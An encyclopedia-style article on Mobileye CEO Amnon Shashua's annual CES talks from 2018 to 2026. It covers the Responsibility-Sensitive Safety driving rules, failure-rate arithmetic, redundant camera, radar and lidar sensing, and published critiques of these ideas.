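# Amnon Shashua's annual CES addresses on self-driving strategy and safety

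## What the CES addresses are

Amnon Shashua is an Israeli computer scientist and the chief executive of Mobileye, a company that supplies carmakers with the chips and software behind driver-assistance features such as automatic emergency braking. Each January he gives a roughly hour-long talk at CES, the technology trade show in Las Vegas, on how engineers should build self-driving cars and when people can trust them. The talk combines a business update with something closer to a university lecture. In the addresses from 2018 to 2026, he keeps returning to the same few ideas: formal rules for safe driving, redundant sensors, maps that ordinary cars help build, and self-driving cars that private buyers can afford.

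### The speaker and his company

Shashua founded Mobileye with Ziv Aviram in 1999. Intel bought the company for $15.3 billion in 2017 and delisted it, and Shashua has been chief executive since then, according to Globes' *Amnon Shashua to step down as Mobileye CEO* (2026). Intel relisted Mobileye in 2022 but still owns about 77% of it, according to Mobileye (2026). Shashua has also held a chair in computer science at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem since 2007. In July 2026 he told Mobileye's board that he would step down once it appointed a successor. Globes' *Mobileye slumps to new low* (2026) reported that the company had not announced one by 25 October.

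So Shashua has a commercial interest in the technical case he makes. Carmakers in the audience choose whose chips go into their next models. Regulators set the terms on which a car may drive itself, and Shashua is open about wanting to influence them. In 2021 he spoke of "evangelizing" Mobileye's safety model to regulatory bodies, as Schultz (2021) recorded in *CES 2021*, a live blog for Intel. Investors also listen. Mobileye opened its slides for the 2026 address with a long legal warning that its forecasts may not come true, then presented a projected revenue pipeline of $24.5 billion.

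Shashua also has a personal financial stake. Globes valued his Mobileye shares at about $156 million in July 2026. He closed that year's address by announcing that Mobileye would buy Mentee Robotics, a humanoid robot maker he had co-founded and held shares in.

Listeners can check Shashua's arguments about sensors for themselves, but the failure rates, costs and launch dates he gives are usually Mobileye's own measurements or targets, so accepting them means trusting the company.

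### The addresses year by year

The series began before 2018. Mobileye's *CES 2025* (2025) counted that year's talk as the tenth, so the first was in about 2016, before Intel bought Mobileye.

| Date | Title | Main theme |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | Towards Autonomous Driving | One development effort for driver assistance and self-driving, with formal safety rules |
| January 2019 | Annual CES presentation | Using self-driving technology to make human-driven cars safer now |
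| 7 January 2020 | Under the Hood of Mobileye's Computer Vision | Driving with cameras alone, and a call for openness from the industry |
| 12 January 2021 | Under the Hood | Crowd-sourced maps, and new radar and laser sensors |
| 5 January 2022 | Under the Hood | Self-driving cars at a price private buyers can pay |
| January 2023 | Now, Next, Beyond | A new vocabulary for the steps from assisted to autonomous driving |
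| January 2024 | Now. Next. Beyond. | Safer driving without a person watching the road, and tools for carmakers to customise how their cars drive |
| 7 January 2025 | Now. Next. Beyond. | Driving everywhere against driving safely |
| 6 January 2026 | Now. Next. Beyond. | Modern AI in driving systems, driverless taxis and humanoid robots |

Shashua gave the 2021 talk from Mobileye's headquarters in Jerusalem, and the company took part in the 2022 show remotely too. In both years he also spoke at a separate Intel press conference. The 2021 press conference was titled "It's Time to Go". At the 2022 one, he made announcements with the heads of Ford and Volkswagen, according to Mobileye's *Prof. Shashua Takes Us 'Under the Hood' at CES 2022* (2022). A quotation labelled only "CES 2022" may therefore come from either the talk or the press conference.

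The 2019 address differs from the others. Globes' *Mobileye shifts focus to safety systems* (2019) remarks on how little Shashua said about driverless cars. He argued that the industry was far from exhausting the potential of driver assistance. He said that equipping every human-driven car with surround cameras, smarter braking and a mathematical model of safe driving could reduce the likelihood of an accident to near zero. The equipment would cost a few hundred dollars per car, and carmakers would avoid the regulatory and psychological problems of removing the driver.

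Shashua made the case in more detail in an editorial published the same week, *Using Autonomous Vehicle Technology to Make Roads Safer Today* (Shashua, 2019). He wrote that the technology to save lives already exists, so waiting for full autonomy would be a moral failure. His main proposal was automatic preventative braking. Ordinary emergency braking brakes hard at the last moment, while preventative braking would use formulas to determine when a car enters a dangerous situation and then slow it slightly, so that the people inside barely notice. Shashua believed this could eliminate a substantial share of the front-to-rear crashes caused by bad driving decisions if every vehicle had a forward-facing camera. He hoped it could eliminate nearly all of them with surround cameras and a map.

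Shashua offered no trial results to support these expectations. They also assume universal adoption, but by his own figures, driver-assistance systems had reached a penetration rate of only 26% in 2018, up from 13% two years earlier.

Shashua changed his emphasis in 2019 but had not given up on autonomy. Globes itself noted one exception, a driverless ride service that Mobileye and Volkswagen were planning in Israel. VentureBeat's *Mobileye plans to deploy fully autonomous cars in 4 years* (2019) reported a second project from the same presentation, with Beijing's public transport company, and its interview with Shashua afterwards was largely about driverless cars.

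### What survives of the talks

Some years are better documented than others. Slides survive from several years, including 2018, 2020, 2022 and 2026. Intel and Mobileye posted replays of most of the later addresses, and Intel's *2020 CES* (2020) also includes Shashua's speaker notes. The fullest written account is the 2021 live blog, which has an entry for almost every minute. That year Shashua spent about 15 minutes on business and the two sensor systems, 22 on maps, 16 on radar and laser sensors, and a few at the end on news. The blog's writer worked in Intel's communications department and called the annual talk one of his favourite hours of the show, so the blog is not a useful source of criticism.

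Slides alone are a poor guide to what Shashua said. In the 2018 set, *Towards Autonomous Driving*, one slide on safety shows 10⁹ and 10⁵ under the phrase "Separating planning from sensing", without units or explanation. In a note attached to the 2026 slides, Mobileye asks readers to view them with the spoken presentation.

### Sensing, planning and acting

A self-driving car senses its surroundings, plans what to do and acts, many times a second. The 2018 slides lay out Mobileye's hardware in this order. Cameras and other sensors feed one chip that handles vision, and a second chip combines the results with radar and laser data and plans the car's actions. Commands then go to the actuators, which steer, brake and accelerate the car.

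Suppose a delivery van is blocking half of a narrow street while a cyclist approaches from the other end. The first stage produces the *sensing state*, a description of the road, the other road users and the obstacles. Here it includes the stationary van, the cyclist's distance and speed, and the width of the gap between the van and the far kerb. The *driving policy*, which engineers also call planning, uses that description to decide what the car does next. The car might wait behind the van or pull round it at once. The last stage turns the decision into steering and braking. By then the cyclist has moved, perhaps in response to the car, and the cycle starts again. The slides describe planning as negotiation in a game with many players because the car and other road users react to each other.

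An accident can begin in either of the first two stages. The sensors may miss the cyclist, or the car may detect the cyclist correctly and pull out anyway. Shashua addresses the first problem with redundant sensors and maps, and the second with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of mathematical rules meant to ensure that the car never causes an accident.

### Levels of automation and where they apply

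The engineering body SAE International sorts automated driving into six levels, numbered 0 to 5. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road at all times. At Level 3 the car drives itself under certain conditions and the person may look away, but must take over when alerted. Within its conditions, a Level 4 car doesn't need a person to take over, because it can bring itself to a safe stop. A Level 5 car would drive itself on any road in any weather. Levels 1 and 2 count as driver assistance, and autonomy begins at Level 3.

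Mobileye adds its own grades, "L2+" and "L2++", for advanced assistance systems. SAE does not define them, and Mobileye's descriptions of them have varied. Mobileye's *Engines Powering L2+ to L4* (2020) pairs L2+ with the phrase "conditional autonomy". Mobileye (2022) used that phrase for Level 3 and above, and called L2+ premium driver assistance. The later usage is clearer because an L2+ driver still has to watch the road.

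In 2023 Shashua proposed plainer terms, which Mobileye (2023) summarised as three distinctions: eyes on or off the road, hands on or off the wheel, and a driver or no driver. *Eyes-on* and *eyes-off* have been standard in the talks since, and they make clear what the person in the driver's seat must do. In 2026 he added "mind-off" for a privately owned car at Level 4.

Describing a self-driving system requires both its level and its *operational design domain* (ODD), meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is designed to drive. Two cars can both be at Level 4 even if one covers a few sunny districts and the other a whole country. The eyes-off system in the 2026 slides has an ODD of highways at up to 130 kilometres an hour. The Israeli ride service that Shashua described to VentureBeat in 2019 was to start on preselected routes within about 11 square kilometres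 of Tel Aviv. He said in the same interview that companies launch in places like Phoenix because snow hides road edges and landmarks from cameras.

### Mean time between failures

The talks share one measure, *mean time between failures* (MTBF), which is the average number of driving hours between failures of a stated kind. If a test fleet drives 10,000 hours and fails five times, its MTBF is 2,000 hours. A failure might be a crash, a missed pedestrian or a moment when a safety driver had to grab the wheel, and figures that count different events are not comparable. A company can also raise its MTBF by limiting the ODD to easier roads.

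The mean time between failures (MTBF) a self-driving system needs depends on whether a human is supervising it. In his 2025 talk, Shashua put the MTBF of Tesla's early approach at 5 to 10 hours, according to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation "Now. Next. Beyond"* (2025). This is a competitor's estimate, used here as an illustration. With an MTBF of ten hours, someone who drives an hour a day would meet a failure about every ten days, which an attentive driver can correct. A fleet of 100,000 driverless cars, each on the road for ten hours a day, would drive a million hours daily. It would average 100,000 failures a day at the same MTBF, and still one a day at an MTBF of a million hours.

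Shashua argued from this in 2021 that driver assistance and autonomous driving differ in mean time between failures (MTBF), not in what the car can do. He said MTBF "should be astronomically higher" once the driver is gone. Schultz noted that Shashua introduced the slide with this point as one of the most critical in the presentation.

Mobileye's products follow the same logic. The company developed a system that drives with cameras alone and sold it as SuperVision, an assistance product that leaves the driver in charge. For self-driving, it adds a second system that uses only radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Mobileye calls the pairing True Redundancy and intends it to raise the mean time between failures (MTBF).

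Shashua regards work on driver assistance and work on autonomy as the same work. The 2018 slides already described the two as "a single effort", and the idea was still present in 2026, when Mobileye rated its L2++ systems as having a mean time between failures (MTBF) suited to eyes-on driving. It also explains why he could spend the 2019 address on driver assistance without changing strategy.

The claim is a simplification, and a convenient one for a company that makes its money from driver assistance. A Level 2 system can leave any trouble to the driver, but a Level 4 system has to deal with it, which takes equipment and behaviour that an assistance system doesn't need, such as a back-up channel that keeps working after a fault and a way of finding a safe place to stop. One could defend the claim by counting every missing ability as a failure, but that would make it nearly true by definition.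 It holds up better for ordinary driving, where two cars can handle the same junction equally well today but differ greatly in how often they make mistakes.

Demonstrations of self-driving cars are hard to interpret. In 2020 Shashua called for more transparency from the industry and showed an unedited 23-minute drive through Jerusalem by a car using only cameras. Intel's *Mobileye Raises the Bar* (2020) describes streets full of pedestrians, delivery vehicles and unguarded intersections. The film is good evidence of what the car could do but much weaker evidence of how rarely it failed. If failures come at a steady average rate, a system with a mean time between failures of only five hours would complete a 23-minute drive without a failure about 93% of the time.

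## Formal rules for safe driving

At CES 2018, Shashua called safety the elephant in the room for self-driving cars. He offered a mathematical proof of safety for the car's decisions, though not for its sensors. He rejected the industry's usual promise that a self-driving car would be statistically better than a human driver.

### The case against a statistical promise

One of his objections is about how a company would answer for a fatal crash. The company could say that its fleet kills fewer people per hour than human drivers do, but in his 2018 slides, *Towards Autonomous Driving*, Shashua asks whether society would be satisfied with that. An average does not explain why a particular car hit a particular person, so a court or regulator cannot use it to judge the crash.

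His other objection is that no company can gather the evidence in time. He argued that to show a car's chance of an accident in any hour is no higher than p, a company must test it for more than 1/p hours, and repeat the test whenever the software changes. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) prove this in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Suppose a car has an accident in any given hour with probability p, independent of what happened in earlier hours. The chance that it drives 1/p hours without one is (1 − p)^(1/p), or about 37% when p is small, so a clean record of that length can't distinguish this car from one that never crashes. The chance that it drives three times as long without an accident is still about 5%.

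The paper puts the rate of fatal accidents for human drivers at one per million hours. Showing that a self-driving car matches that rate would take more than a million hours of driving, or 30 million miles at 30 miles an hour. The three Mobileye researchers thought society would want machines to be a thousand times safer, a target inspired by airbags and aviation, which would require 30 billion miles. Testing would have to start again after a change to even one line of the planning code, because the change might have introduced a new failure.

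They also rejected the usual substitutes for road miles. Counting how often a safety driver takes over produces more data, but a company can keep the count low by testing on quiet roads. A simulator has to reproduce how people react to the car. One checked against an old version of the software may miss a crash that happens because the new version occasionally makes an odd movement that confuses other drivers.

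The Register's *Mobileye's autonomous cars are heading to California* (2018), a sceptical account of a talk Shashua gave that May, called the billion-hour figure a straw man because nobody had proposed such a test. The objection is fair as a point about regulation, but the statistical difficulty is real. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) credits Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, with a similar finding in 2016, a year before Mobileye's paper. The time needed for testing depends heavily on the target number of hours. The fleet of 100,000 cars imagined earlier would drive a million hours in a day, enough to begin a comparison with human drivers, but would need almost three years to reach a billion, by which time the public would already be sharing the road with it.

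Sensing is easier to test than planning because engineers can check the software's output against recordings. A planning decision changes what other road users do next, so a recording can't show how they would have responded. Shashua therefore wanted to rule out planning errors by proof and use data to test only sensing. The unlabelled 10⁹ and 10⁵ on his 2018 slide are hours of driving. According to the paper, separating sensing from planning and adding redundant sensors would cut the data needed from a billion hours to about 100,000.

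### What RSS requires

No car can avoid every accident. On a busy motorway, a car with others on every side can do nothing if one of them swerves into it. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) has the narrower aim that a car should never cause an accident and should respond properly to other people's mistakes. It is modelled on the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others.

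The 2018 slides give four common-sense rules for deciding who is responsible:

1. A hit from behind is not the front car's fault.
2. The exception is when the front car has cut in recklessly.
3. Right of way is given, not taken.
4. Drivers must be careful where visibility is limited.

An October 2018 version of the paper rewrites these rules as instructions to the driver and adds a fifth: if you can avoid an accident without causing another, you must.

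RSS expresses its rules mathematically through three definitions. A *safe distance* leaves enough room to avoid a collision even if the other road user does the worst that RSS assumes possible. RSS measures this distance both along the lane and across it. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) explains that a *dangerous situation* exists when both distances are too short. For example, a car level with another in the next lane is too close lengthways but not sideways, so the situation is not dangerous. The *proper response* is what a car must do once a situation becomes dangerous. When following another car, it must start to brake within a set response time and keep braking at a set minimum rate until the distance is safe again. If it has stopped, it must stay stopped while the danger lasts.

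A proof by induction shows that a car obeying these rules never hits the car in front. The car starts in a safe situation. Whenever the situation turns dangerous, the proper response prevents a collision until the distance is safe again or the car has stopped. The car then continues from a safe position, and the same reasoning applies. The car never has to predict a long chain of events, such as an aggressive merge that makes the car behind swerve into someone else. Shashua calls such chains the butterfly effect.

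In traffic, the car calculates its proper response to each road user separately and follows the strictest limit. This works because the definitions never call for conflicting responses. If RSS also required a car to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, that duty could clash with the duty to brake for the car in front.

In the 2018 design, a planner trained by reinforcement learning, a method based on trial and reward, handles comfort, and RSS checks its decisions for safety. Intel (2019) recommended that the whole industry use the same arrangement, with a layer of fixed rules checking the decisions of a learned system.

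### The safe following distance

For two cars travelling in the same direction, the RSS paper gives the minimum safe distance as follows, with its symbols shortened here:

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / (2b₁) − v₂² / (2b₂)

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. The symbols are:

- v₁ and v₂, the speeds of the rear car and the front car
- ρ, the response time before the rear car starts to brake
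- a, the most the rear car may accelerate during that time
- b₁, the least braking the rear car then applies
- b₂, the hardest braking the rear car has to expect from the front car

The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping.

For example, say both cars are driving at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and the front car may brake at up to 8 m/s². The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond and may accelerate at up to 3 m/s² during that time, so it could cover about 15 metres and reach 31.5 m/s before braking. If it is sure to brake at 4 m/s² or more, it could need another 124 metres to stop, while the front car could stop in 56. The safe distance is therefore about 83 metres. It falls to about 21 metres if the rear car is sure to brake at 8 m/s² or more.

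The safe distance also depends on how hard the front car is assumed to brake. If the rear car had to allow for a front car that could stop instantly, the distance would rise from 83 metres to 139. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that normal traffic could not flow under that assumption. They argue that regulators should set the values, because these determine what each driver may assume about the others.

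### From Mobileye's model to an industry standard

Mobileye and Intel sought that agreement in 2019. At CES, Intel announced that the parts maker Valeo would help to develop standards, that the Chinese technology company Baidu had built an open-source version of RSS, and that the standards body China ITS had approved a proposal for a standard based on RSS. In June, Jack Weast, who worked for both companies, said that there was still no standard defining what it means for an autonomous vehicle to "drive safely" (Weast (2019)).

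Weast became chair of a working group at the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, to write a standard. The project's original title began "A Formal Model for Safety Considerations", according to Mobileye's *Responsibility Sensitive Safety Gains Traction Worldwide*. *Metrics and Assumptions in Safety Assurance* (2020), a set of slides from the group, reports that members contributed models called Safety Force Field and Rulebook as well as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), and that the vice-chair came from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company. The chipmaker Nvidia developed Safety Force Field. In *Innovation Requires Originality*, Mobileye had publicly accused Nvidia of copying RSS.

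The standard, IEEE 2846, came out in April 2022 under a different title, "Assumptions for Models in Safety-Related Automated Vehicle Behavior". IEEE (2022) reported that Weast had stepped down and that a Waymo employee was acting chair. The standard lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that any safety model must consider in certain scenarios. The group had discussed, for example, how fast a hidden pedestrian might be moving. The standard doesn't cover errors in perception and prediction, and IEEE says it doesn't guarantee the safety of the overall system. A guide published in 2024 describes how to find suitable values, and IEEE lists a 2025 amendment on lane changes and more types of road user.

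So Mobileye persuaded the industry that a safety model should state its assumptions, but the standard doesn't oblige anyone to use the RSS formula.

While the group was still at work, Shashua explained the idea to a wider audience at CES 2021, in a remote conversation about artificial intelligence with the newspaper columnist Thomas Friedman. Mobileye quotes him asking how to "translate 'be careful' into code", the problem that had led to RSS. People can leave the word vague because a court will decide afterwards whether a driver was careful enough, but programmers have to define it beforehand. In the worked example, 21 metres and 83 metres are both careful, given different assumptions about the brakes.

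### Imitation and unreasonable risk

In a late 2024 presentation that was not part of CES, Shashua described another use for RSS. End-to-end learning trains one network to go straight from sensor input to a driving path. In *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz argue that such a network has an "AV alignment" problem if it learns by imitating people. Its training rewards it for predicting the path a human driver would usually take, even when that path is wrong and the correct one is rare. Most drivers slow down at a stop sign without stopping completely, and the network learns to do the same. It also learns from drivers who push into queues.

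They compare this with language models, which developers train further on human feedback so that the models learn to tell good answers from bad ones. In Mobileye's system, RSS is supposed to make that distinction for driving. They add that end-to-end developers still rely on hand-written rules, but in preparing the training data rather than in the car, because someone has to decide which human driving is fit to learn from.

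This is a good argument against pure imitation, but a weaker one for RSS. A developer could filter the data or reward full stops directly, as the comparison with language models suggests. RSS also wouldn't obviously prevent rolling stops, since a rolling stop at an empty junction with clear views endangers nobody and breaks none of the five rules.

Shashua's 2025 CES address extended the argument from single decisions to the whole car. He argued that a self-driving system must match a human driver's mean time between failures (MTBF), but that this is not enough. Mobileye's slides gave two reasons. Human statistics include drunk and texting drivers, so they make a poor standard. People also expect a driver to respond properly even to extremely rare events, such as a baby lying on the road. A car that always failed to detect a baby there could still have an excellent MTBF, because the situation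 hardly ever arises.

Shashua therefore added a second requirement, the absence of "unreasonable risk". Failing to stop for a baby is an unreasonable risk, while two tyres going flat at once is a reasonable one. His slides list four types of error, each with its own remedy.

| Type of error | Example | Mobileye's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The car misreads what another road user intends | RSS, to rule out unreasonable planning errors |
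| Identifiable | A sensor or computer fails | Detect the fault and stop on the shoulder |
| Reproducible | The car misses an obstacle without knowing it, and engineers can repeat the failure on a test track | Eliminate the unreasonable cases and publish where the boundary lies |
| Black swan | A rare failure that nobody can easily predict or reproduce | Redundancy, so that at least two subsystems must fail together |

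In 2018, Shashua dismissed the promise to be statistically better than a human driver. By November 2024, *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) had made matching human statistics one of its two requirements. This partly reverses the 2018 position and is a far easier target than a thousandfold improvement.

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) traces the phrase "unreasonable risk" to ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for electrical and electronic systems. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) already describes avoiding such risk as central to leading safety methods. Mobileye adds that a developer should publish the boundary it uses between reasonable and unreasonable risk. But under the ISO definition, a risk is unreasonable if society's moral standards make it unacceptable, and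 a company can't settle that by publishing its own boundary. Mobileye says elsewhere that regulators should define "reasonable risk" for driving decisions.

### Where the guarantee can fail

The proof covers only planning. A self-driving car could still hit the car ahead if its sensors miss it, as *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out. The danger was clear by March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. In *When It Comes to AV Safety, Experience Counts* (2018), Shashua wrote that even detecting and classifying objects is challenging. He had run Mobileye's driver-assistance software on footage of the police video playing on a television screen, and it detected her about one second before impact. With the half-second response time used in the example above, that would leave half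 a second for braking.

Mobileye replies that it never meant RSS to cover sensing. It measures perception failures separately, tries to make them rare through redundant sensors, and keeps its goal of zero failures for the driving policy. That division is sensible, but it means "never cause an accident" applies only to the driving policy. Passengers are exposed to errors in both sensing and driving policy, and the evidence about sensing is still statistical.

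Physical conditions cause problems even when the sensors work. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, praised Mobileye in 2017 for making a rigorous start, according to comments reproduced in Ameya360's *Experts Weigh in on Mobileye's AV Safety Model*. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) later examined the formula closely in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*. The study was not fully independent, since Intel paid for it and Weast was the Intel engineer promoting RSS as a standard, but its findings still raise problems for Mobileye.

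Koopman and his co-authors found that the formula compares only where the two cars come to rest. If the rear car has much better brakes, it can hit the front car while both are still moving, even though its calculated stopping point is further back. For example, the rear car might be travelling at 30 m/s and able to brake at 8 m/s², while the front car is travelling at 20 m/s and can brake at only 3 m/s². With the same response time and acceleration as before, the original formula gives a safe distance of about 11 metres, but the cars will collide unless the gap is at least 23 metres. The researchers added a term to cover such cases.

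A harder problem is that a car can't exactly measure everything that affects braking, such as ice, slopes, bends, worn tyres and overheated brakes. The front car may also stop faster than any brakes allow, for instance by hitting a boulder that has just fallen onto the road. For two cars at 25 m/s, Koopman and colleagues calculated safe distances from 1.4 metres to 727 metres, depending on how well each could brake. The longest distance applies when the rear car is on ice and the front car has excellent grip. A car that always kept that distance would be too cautious to be useful on a dry summer day.

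The RSS paper allows for different values on wet or icy roads. Koopman and his co-authors developed this into "micro-ODDs", small sets of conditions such as dry, flat pavement, each with its own limits and proof. The car would switch between them as conditions changed. The uncertainty would then be about whether the car has chosen the right set, which is still a matter of probability.

Later work confirms that choosing the values is difficult. *VLM-CASE* (2026) cites studies of real driving in which values fitted to average human behaviour could be too risky in bad conditions and too slow in good ones. *ScenePilot* (2026) describes the RSS distances as intentionally conservative. Mobileye accepts that there is a trade-off between safety and traffic flow, and regards making it explicit as a strength of RSS. Its example is a street lined with parked cars, where the safest car would crawl in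 case a child on an electric bike shot out. No human drives like that, because society accepts some risk in return for getting around. RSS therefore proves that a car keeps within a level of risk that someone has chosen, and making that choice requires evidence about how people really brake and behave.

RSS also faces the moral objection that avoiding blame is not the same as preventing harm. Intel invited this objection by launching RSS as a way to ensure that a car "does not cause accidents for which it can be blamed". The Register worried that self-driving cars could have more accidents than human drivers and still pass if they did not "cause" those accidents by the company's own definition. Mobileye's later requirement to match human drivers' overall statistics largely addresses that concern.

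Shashua had answered the general charge in November 2017, writing in *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All* that human judgement includes "avoiding accidents and not merely avoiding blame". A car with a green light must not drive into someone who has run the red, and it may cross a solid line to avoid a collision. He also reported that Mobileye had checked RSS against 37 types of crash, which cover 99.4% of the six million in a US government study, and found none where it assigned blame in a way that defied common sense. But that test checked whether RSS assigns blame correctly, and a car can be blameless in a crash it could have made less serious.

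RSS forbids a car to escape one crash by causing another, even a milder one, so it can allow the worse crash to happen. If a lorry drifts into a self-driving car's lane and the only way out is to scrape an empty parked car, the self-driving car must stay in its lane and brake. Shashua defends the rule by arguing that a car can't reliably judge which crash would be worse, since there might be a baby in the back seat of the car it chose to hit. He added that if society preferred to let cars cause a milder crash to avoid a worse one, Mobileye could change the rules so that whoever started the chain of events took the blame for all of it.

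## Redundant sensing and compound AI

The RSS proof covers only driving decisions, so Shashua needed another way to make perception errors rare. His approach, True Redundancy, pairs a camera system with a radar-lidar system. The two share no sensors, and each must be able to drive the car alone. Most other developers combine the data from all their sensors into one picture of the road.

In *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale*, a 2020 Mobileye essay, Shashua compares the design to carrying both an iPhone and an Android phone. If the phones crash independently, the chance that both crash at once is the chance that one crashes multiplied by the chance that the other does.

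### Two systems that each drive alone

In its 2020 slides, Mobileye set a target of one safety-critical perception error in 10 million hours. Two independent systems could reach it if each failed about once in 3,200 hours, because 3,200 squared is roughly 10 million. Mobileye raised this to 10,000 hours as a safety margin. It compared that to driving two hours a day for ten years without a critical mistake, though 10,000 hours at that rate would take nearly fourteen years.

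Cameras make this difficult because they don't measure distance directly. One of Mobileye's solutions is "vidar" (visual lidar), in which a neural network compares overlapping images from several cameras and estimates the depth of each point. The result resembles a lidar scan, so Mobileye can run lidar-style software on it to find objects. Vidar helps with shapes that other camera software handles badly, such as a load that sticks out behind a lorry well above the road. The 2020 slides list it as one of six methods for detecting objects, but all six depend on the same cameras, so a dirty lens could affect them all.

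The Register objected in 2018 that a camera-first design conveniently suited a company whose patents were in cameras. It quoted General Motors' technology chief, Jon Lauckner, who considered lidar critical to the primary sensor system. The objection is reasonable, but it concerns which system should lead, which doesn't change the arithmetic of redundancy.

The car used the camera system in the unedited Jerusalem drive that Shashua showed in 2020. Intel gave the drive's length as 23 minutes, while Mobileye gave it as 25 in its slides. Mobileye later released a 40-minute drive, filmed from a drone, and said that the only intervention was to change the drone's battery. The route was part of the 160 miles of Jerusalem streets that Mobileye used for development. Both films are far too short to test the target of 10,000 hours. To demonstrate that with 95% confidence, the car would need to drive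 about 30,000 hours without a failure, the equivalent of 78,000 drives of 23 minutes. The films also can't show how often the camera system and the radar-lidar system fail together, because the cars had no radar or lidar.

### When failures share a cause

Suppose each system fails once in 10,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both systems fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours. But if 1% of failures have a cause that disables both systems, these shared failures alone occur once in a million hours, and the car misses Mobileye's 2020 target by a factor of ten. The car could meet the target only if fewer than about one failure in a thousand had a shared cause.

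*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated...* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) gives the general formula for the probability that two systems both fail. If each fails with a small probability p, and the correlation between their failures is ρ, that probability is about ρp + p². The first term dominates unless ρ is as small as p.

They also measured the correlation between the errors of small image-recognition networks. It was above 0.7 for two networks trained on the same images and about 0.6 for two trained on separate images. In another test, five networks were each given images of the same three-dimensional digits from a different angle, a crude substitute for different sensors, and the average correlation fell to 0.24. These results don't transfer directly to cameras and radar, which differ far more than two views of a digit.

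Their mathematical result is more troubling for Mobileye. Proving that the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. Mobileye had hoped that redundancy would cut the testing from a billion hours to about 100,000. Tests of that length could establish how often each subsystem fails, but not that their failures are independent.

Different sensing systems can fail from the same cause. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which rain or water degrades cameras, lidar and radar, although radar copes best with bad weather. The review found no systematic catalogue of how different faults interact. An outdated map could also mislead both of Mobileye's systems. Mobileye's slides from 2020, 2022, 2025 and 2026 give no measured rate at which both systems fail together.

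### Radar, lidar and the third vote

When a car has only two sensing systems, it has no way to settle a disagreement between them. If it brakes whenever either one reports an obstacle, it misses fewer obstacles but brakes more often for ones that don't exist. In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore proposed a majority vote, which requires three systems. According to Schultz, Shashua set the goal in 2021 of making radar and lidar each good enough to work on its own.

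Standard car radar had too little resolution for this. Mobileye planned an "imaging radar" with 2,304 virtual channels instead of 192, to pick out a motorcycle among larger vehicles. It also planned to use Intel's chip technology to build its own lidar, which would measure an object's speed as well as its distance. In *Mobileye Under the Hood*, Shashua (2022) said that by 2025 he wanted imaging radars all round the car and a single lidar at the front, with a target price below $1,000. The car would have three kinds of sensor facing forwards and two in every other direction.

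The lidar never reached production. In September 2024 Mobileye (2024) announced that it was closing the lidar unit, which employed about 100 people and would cost about $60 million that year. It cited progress in its cameras and imaging radar and the falling price of other companies' lidars. According to Fierce Electronics' *Mobileye ends lidar R&D, but not its belief in 'True Redundancy'*, a spokesman said that True Redundancy was unaffected and that Mobileye would buy lidar from suppliers.

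The radar has done better. In its 2025 slides, Mobileye reports tests in which a carmaker required detection beyond 130 metres. The radar detected a dummy lying on an open road at 181 to 214 metres, and one near a guard rail at 136 to 143 metres. Mobileye selected these results from hundreds, and they measure range, not how often the radar misses something.

Mobileye's 2026 slides still show many lidars. Volkswagen's ID. Buzz robotaxi has 13 cameras, five imaging radars, three long-range lidars and six short-range ones, though another slide shows nine. Mobileye now plans the arrangement with one long-range lidar for 2030. Lidar becomes optional that year for privately owned cars with a wider ODD. A car without it would have no third kind of sensor to settle a disagreement between cameras and radar.

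### Primary, guardian and fallback

A majority vote among three sensors can decide whether to brake, but not where the lane is, because their estimates of its position will all differ slightly. In 2025 Shashua presented Primary-Guardian-Fallback (PGF) as a majority rule for such cases. The primary and the fallback each predict the lane, and the guardian only checks whether the primary's prediction is valid. The car uses the primary's prediction if it is valid and the fallback's if it is not.

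Imagine roadworks where old lane markings are still visible beside the new ones. The primary follows the old markings towards a barrier. The guardian rejects that path, and the car takes the fallback's path along the new markings. The guardian fails if it accepts a wrong path or rejects a correct one, which gives eight cases:

| Parts that fail | What the car does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Uses the primary's correct path | Correct |
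| Primary | Rejects the wrong path and uses the fallback's | Correct |
| Guardian | Rejects a correct path and uses the fallback's, which is also correct | Correct |
| Fallback | Uses the primary's correct path | Correct |
| Primary and guardian | Accepts the primary's wrong path | Wrong |
| Primary and fallback | Rejects one wrong path and uses another | Wrong |
| Guardian and fallback | Rejects a correct path and uses a wrong one | Wrong |
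| All three | Accepts the primary's wrong path | Wrong |

So PGF fails exactly when at least two parts fail. If each part fails independently with probability ε, the probability that PGF fails is 3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³, which simplifies to 3ε² − 2ε³. If ε is one in a thousand, PGF fails about three times in a million.

PGF also relies on independence, which is more plausible in some of Mobileye's uses than in others. To detect physical objects, the guardian checks the RSS rules against camera, radar and lidar separately and takes a two-out-of-three vote. The lane system has three different networks, but the slides list only cameras and the map as inputs, so low sun on a wet road could mislead all three networks.

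PGF also doesn't make weak components acceptable. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), which describes a very similar design, concludes from the car industry's functional safety standard that each redundant channel must still be built to the original level of integrity.

### From ten hours to a thousand

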